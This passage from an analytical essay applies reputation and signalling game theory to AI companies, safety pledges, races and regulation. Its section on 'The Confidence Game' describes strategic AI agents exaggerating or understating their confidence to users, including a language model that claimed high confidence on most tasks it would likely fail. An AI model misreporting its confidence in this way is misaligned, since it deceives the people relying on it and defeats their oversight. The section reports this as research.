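Some company leaders responded to the weakness of voluntary pledges by asking for common rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led, industry-funded organisation that would test advanced models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities before release. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), he modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Testing could be voluntary at first and might later become a condition for releasing a model in the United States.

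This proposal addresses the problem Anthropic described, since a rule that binds every developer does not penalise the careful ones. But a large company with a strong testing team might want the rule whatever its motives, like the low-cost leader in Denicolò's model. A body that depends on industry funding would also have to show that the industry had not captured it. A regulator could learn more about Google DeepMind's motives from whether it shared its testing methods with competitors and whether it still supported the plan once the tests threatened to delay one of its own models.

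The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. One reviewer, David Krueger, still welcomed recent gestures by chief executives towards a coordinated pause or slowdown.

A company that offers to pause training if everyone else does risks almost nothing as long as it expects somebody to refuse. A regulator could learn more from the offer if the company also agreed in advance to inspections that could confirm whether it had stopped.

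## Why do the predictions fail when they do?

The pledge game assumes that motives and stakes stay fixed, that a firm's record lasts, and that the regulator deals with one firm that has one hidden trait. AI companies and their regulators seldom meet all these conditions. When a condition fails, early good conduct may be weaker evidence than the model implies, or may never occur. Even when all the conditions hold, the same facts often fit more than one equilibrium.

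### Motives that change

Evidence about a player's motives today is useful later only if those motives last. Most signalling models assume they do by giving each player a fixed type. In practice, motives can change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. In their case, a rival state wonders whether the United States would use powerful AI to threaten its survival. America's present leaders might prove that they would not, but an election could replace them, and their own aims might change as domination became achievable.

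In the formal version, the rival can start a preventive war now, which costs it c, or wait. If it waits and the United States turns aggressive, it loses a larger amount, V. If p is the probability that a restrained United States turns aggressive, waiting costs the rival pV on average, so it waits only if

p ≤ c / V.

Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination. Even if it were certain that America's present intentions were good, it would attack if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance of those intentions changing.

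The same arithmetic limits how long a regulator can rely on a firm's proof of sincerity. Suppose strict oversight costs the public 10 and abused trust costs it 100. If a sincere firm has a 3 per cent chance each year of coming under opportunistic management, the chance that it has changed is 9 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after four. Light oversight is worthwhile only while that chance is below 10 per cent, so one proof could justify it for three years but not for four.

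The formula exaggerates the danger when the signal is a large penalty. Such a penalty would still deter a restrained state that turned aggressive, just as it deters an opportunistic firm. So p should include only changes so extreme that the new leaders would accept the penalty. This gives a regulator a reason to prefer a contract to evidence of good character, because a contract also binds future managers.

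One fix is to repeat the reassurance. Patell and Guest suggest continuous diplomacy for states, and a regulator could ask for fresh evidence whenever a firm changed hands. A more ambitious fix is a "foreclosure guarantee", which removes the option of misbehaving, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But nobody yet knows how to make such refusals fully reliable. A rival state would also have to confirm that no secret systems existed and that the restricted systems would not help build unrestricted successors.

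### A prize that outgrows the penalty

In the pledge game, both sides know from the start how much an opportunistic firm could gain by abusing trust. Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem arises when the later prize outweighs any penalty a player could plausibly accept today. A penalty of 60 deters a state that would gain 50 from domination, but not one that would gain 500. If AI made the economy grow enormously, a sum that seems huge now might also seem trivial later.

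The prize can also weaken those who would punish a broken promise. States hold one another to their promises partly because they will have to deal with one another again, and a dominant state might no longer care about future dealings.

Spending in advance doesn't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. The aggressive state has more to gain from reassuring others, so it will match whatever the restrained state spends, just as the opportunistic firm would build an expensive laboratory to win trust.

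Patell and Guest's repairs try to make the penalty grow with the gain from a breach. A state could deposit assets with a third party and add to them as its economy grew, or choose assets that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Punishment could also be automatic, as it was designed to be under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A regulator could set fines as a share of a firm's revenue, but the gain from a breach might grow faster than revenue.

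A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure that the other state will ever be able to dominate it. If the rival in the earlier example sees only a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain that power, it can tolerate a 33 per cent chance that America would misuse it, instead of 10 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is hard to demonstrate in the worst case but more feasible when rivals have realistic doubts about future dominance.

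### Do reputations last?

Two well-known theorems about long relationships seem to contradict each other. One shows that a patient player can get nearly all the benefits of a good reputation, and the other shows that the reputation eventually disappears.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player that faces a series of short-lived ones. They assumed the short-lived players see some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always behaves in the way it would most like to commit itself to. They proved that if the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would get from a binding commitment.

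Good conduct can surprise others only a limited number of times. Suppose firms see a 1 per cent chance that a regulator is the kind that inspects thoroughly every year. They obey the rules if they think a thorough inspection is more likely than not, and disobey otherwise. Each time they disobey and then see a thorough inspection, Bayes' rule at least doubles their estimate that the regulator is of that kind. Six doublings take the estimate from 1 to 64 per cent, and from then on they obey. A regulator that inspects thoroughly every year therefore faces disobedience in at most six years. If it values each year at 99 per cent of the one before, those six years carry only about 6 per cent of the total weight, even if they come first.

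Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, examined what happens later if others see conduct only through noisy results. In their example, recast here as a firm and its customers, the firm earns 2 from careful work and 3 from careless work when customers trust it, and 0 and 1 when they don't. Suppose careful work produces a good result 80 per cent of the time and careless work 20 per cent. If customers know that the firm simply maximises its profit, it can average at most 1.67, however patient it is. If they think it might be committed to careful work, a sufficiently patient firm averages nearly 2 in every equilibrium.

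But customers will almost certainly discover in the end that the firm is not committed. Suppose an uncommitted firm always worked carefully. Customers would then expect the same results from it as from a committed firm, so a bad result would not harm its reputation, and it would have no reputational reason to be careful. It must therefore be careless some of the time, and over many periods customers can detect this from the results. Cripps and colleagues prove this for any conduct that the firm would not choose in a single encounter, provided that customers have a unique best response to that conduct. If customers could see the work itself, a reputation could last for ever, because a single lapse could expose the firm and end their trust.

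Both theorems can hold because Levine and Fudenberg calculate the player's average payoff from the start, while Cripps and colleagues fix the player's patience and look at the distant future. Suppose a firm values each period at 95 per cent of the one before, earns 2 for 100 periods, then loses its reputation and earns 1. Its weighted average is 1.994, because the first 100 periods account for more than 99 per cent of the weight. A more patient firm's reputation has to last longer to produce the same average. In the related model in *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020), a seller can beat its ordinary payoff only while buyers are still learning about the seller. In the seller's best equilibria, this phase grows without limit as patience increases.

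The firm's average offers little reassurance to customers who arrive after the first 100 periods. A regulator responsible for public safety in every period should therefore care more about the second theorem than the firm does. The regulator may also not know how long an existing relationship has lasted.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should keep renewing the doubt about a player's type, for example by letting the type change at random. Customers then never become certain, so the firm always has a reason to show that it is trustworthy. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson later studied this case in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (2012). A change of management can therefore make a one-off signal worthless while giving the next managers a reason to behave well.

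Better monitoring is another possible remedy, but it can make good conduct less informative. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (Khachatryan and Lukyanov, 2025) models an established firm that can respond to an early competitor by cutting its own costs. A capable firm profits from this at once, whereas a less capable one loses money and does it only to discourage later competitors. The more often an outside body publishes what the firm did, the more often the less capable type imitates the capable one. To illustrate with the pledge game, suppose 40 per cent of firms are sincere, and wider publicity raises the share of opportunistic firms that keep a pledge from 25 to 50 per cent. The public gets more good conduct, but the chance that a firm that keeps its pledge is sincere falls from 73 to 57 per cent.

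Reputation also depends on records that are hard to erase. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a market where opportunistic firms can delete parts of their history. If firms live long enough, a very patient one still gets close to its worst payoff in every equilibrium, even when opportunistic firms are rare. Customers expect an honest firm to have a very long record, so they distrust short ones, and a new firm builds its reputation too slowly to benefit much. Some AI companies have changed their safety frameworks without listing the changes. Such changes would be easier to notice if a regulator kept dated copies of the frameworks.

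### Racing against rivals

Competition may lead a firm to cut back on safety, whatever its motives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

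When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The winner's expected payoff is −10 and every other firm's is −20, so a firm that believes somebody will achieve AGI would rather be the winner.

A regulator that ignored the race would misjudge the firms in it. Suppose it thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and 80 per cent of opportunistic firms would drop a safeguard. If only 10 per cent of sincere firms would drop it when they face one rival, then the probability that a firm that drops it is sincere falls from 50 to 11 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere firms would drop it when they face many rivals, the probability falls only to 43 per cent.

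Anthropic used a similar argument about competition when it withdrew its general promise to pause. In the Chicago model, however, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave them all better off (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). The model assumes that every firm fears the catastrophe, so the effect would be weaker if the least careful firm did not believe in the danger.

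Restraint by one firm is therefore most useful when rivals can rely on it, and an informal pledge may not be enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, mergers and a cautious public project among the policies that can help. More resources per firm always speed up AGI, but when there are few firms they can also improve safety, so limiting computing power could then increase the risk.

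Common rules can act as a commitment device, but a badly designed rule can reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two firms share equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. If the law requires a total of only 0.9 and holds the specialist responsible for meeting it, the developer adds nothing, because it loses 0.1 in revenue but saves 0.25 in costs. The specialist still makes a small profit by adding the whole 0.9, so the rule lowers total safety from 1 to 0.9.

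If the law instead required the developer to add at least 0.6 and the specialist to bring the total to 1.2, each firm's profit would rise from 0.75 to 0.84. Each firm had made little effort because it paid the full cost of its own effort and received half the benefit, so its low effort was not evidence of bad motives.

### Sharing a reputation

Firms also suffer from one another's past conduct when outsiders can't fully observe each firm's record. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models a group in which honest members never cheat, dishonest members always cheat, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. Each trading partner has some chance of discovering that a member has cheated before, but doesn't know how long the member has been in the group.

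Suppose the group is made up of suppliers, 40 per cent of them honest, 10 per cent dishonest and 50 per cent opportunistic. Every year a tenth of them leave and are replaced by new suppliers with the same mix of motives. Customers discover past cheating half the time, and they offer a supplier their best contract only if they are at least 80 per cent sure that he won't cheat. If the opportunists behave honestly, the chance that a supplier with no known offence won't cheat is 94 per cent. If they all cheat, it is 55 per cent.

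Customers' trust and suspicion can both sustain themselves. Suppose a supplier gains 1.5 a year by cheating, the best contract is worth 4 more than the alternative, and he values next year's earnings at 85 per cent of this year's, allowing for the chance that he leaves. When customers are trusting, cheating this year gives him an even chance of losing 4 next year. That expected loss is worth 1.7 today, more than the 1.5 he would gain, so he stays honest. When customers are suspicious, he won't get the best contract even if he is honest, so he has no reason not to cheat.

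A single bad year can move the group permanently from trust to suspicion. Suppose an unusual temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once. In Tirole's model, they then keep cheating because their reputations are damaged. Even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, it would take until the eighth year for customers to be 80 per cent sure of a supplier with no known offence. A newcomer who expects seven years of distrust gains about 6.8 by cheating during them and loses at most 4.3 afterwards, so he cheats too. Later newcomers face the same choice and also cheat, so trust never returns.

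With these numbers, a tough one-year crackdown would not restore trust either, though a longer one might. Suspicion would also stop sustaining itself if customers became better at discovering past offences, but they would have to detect them about 93 per cent of the time. In the version published in 1996, Tirole derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

If the public treated AI companies as one group, a careful new company might gain little from years of restraint once another company had a scandal. Reliable records for each firm, published by a regulator, would give the new company more reason to be careful than a general campaign to restore trust in the industry.

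### Honest or able?

An accident may mean that a firm lied about its safety or that it judged its safety badly. Most of the models allow for uncertainty about only one of these traits, the firm's honesty or its judgement. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) allows for uncertainty about both honesty and ability. In its model, an AI agent knows whether its chance of completing a task is high or low, and reports one or the other to the user. The user then pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one tries to earn as much in fees as possible. Agents also differ in ability, which determines how often their chance of success is high.

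One observation can improve the user's opinion of one trait and worsen her opinion of the other. Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent is honest and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that it is able. Able agents are confident on 80 per cent of tasks and less able ones on 40 per cent, but strategic agents always claim to be confident. If the agent admits to low confidence, she knows it is honest, but the probability that it is able falls to 25 per cent. If it claims high confidence and succeeds, her opinion of its ability improves, but she becomes slightly less sure that it is honest, because strategic agents make that claim more often.

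Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when a failure followed a confident report. A strategic agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation for honesty.

A strategic agent may also understate its confidence. The user learns how well the agent performs only if she gives it the task, so it can avoid an embarrassing failure by persuading her not to. This happens only if she thinks honest agents are in the minority. Similarly, an AI company that postponed a release could be showing caution or avoiding a test that would expose its weaknesses.

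When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it the true odds, it reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicted in situations where a strategic agent should always exaggerate, but its reports still eliminated 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained, so a more sceptical user could not have recovered it.

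A regulator could reduce the confusion by testing a random sample of systems, whatever the firm said about them. The firm could then no longer choose which evidence the regulator saw. The regulator could judge the firm's ability from the results, and its honesty by comparing them with the firm's claims. Random testing would work less well for rare disasters, since a few tests might show neither ability nor honesty.

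### Several predictions at once

Even when all the earlier assumptions hold, a model may not predict a single outcome. In long relationships without hidden types, folk theorems show that patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. In Cripps and colleagues' example, a patient firm known to maximise its profit could earn an average payoff anywhere from 1 to 1.67. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* gives sharper payoff predictions as a main reason to study reputation. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, for instance, rules out low payoffs for a patient player, but it is much less informative about what the player does in any given year.

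Game theorists use refinements, which are extra rules for discarding equilibria that seem unreasonable. The intuitive criterion discards those that depend on implausible beliefs about an unexpected act. Arghal and colleagues instead discard an equilibrium if another way of playing the last period would make both sides strictly better off. Their rule assumes that the two sides can coordinate on the better outcome, which is easier for a regulator and one large firm than for thousands of strangers.

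Ordinary data seldom show whether a refinement is right. The intuitive criterion, for example, concerns how people would interpret acts that nobody takes in equilibrium, so those interpretations usually go unobserved. Sometimes knowing a group's history allows a definite prediction without a refinement. In Tirole's model, trust and corruption are both possible at the outset, but only corruption is possible after the bad year.

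A theory that allows both pooling and separation is hard to refute because an outsider can explain almost any early conduct by choosing suitable motives and payoffs. Suppose 80 of 100 firms run a promised safety test. All 80 may be sincere, and the other 20 may be opportunistic firms that break their word at once because they have little to gain later. Alternatively, 40 may be sincere and two thirds of the rest may imitate them. Or only 20 may be sincere, and three quarters of the rest may imitate them because the regulator is easily convinced.

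The firms' later conduct can help tell these explanations apart. If the regulator trusts all 80 firms and they have nothing more to gain from a good reputation, none should break their promises in the first case, half should in the second and three quarters in the third. But if none does, a defender of the theory can reply that the last period has not yet arrived. If firms that were predicted to imitate sincere ones break their promises early, the defender can say they cared less about the future than expected.

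To test the predictions properly, an analyst would have to state beforehand what each side stood to gain, when the relationship would end and which equilibrium refinement applied. Camerer and Weigelt came close in their lending experiments because they set the payoffs and the number of rounds themselves, but they still had to estimate a homemade prior from the results.
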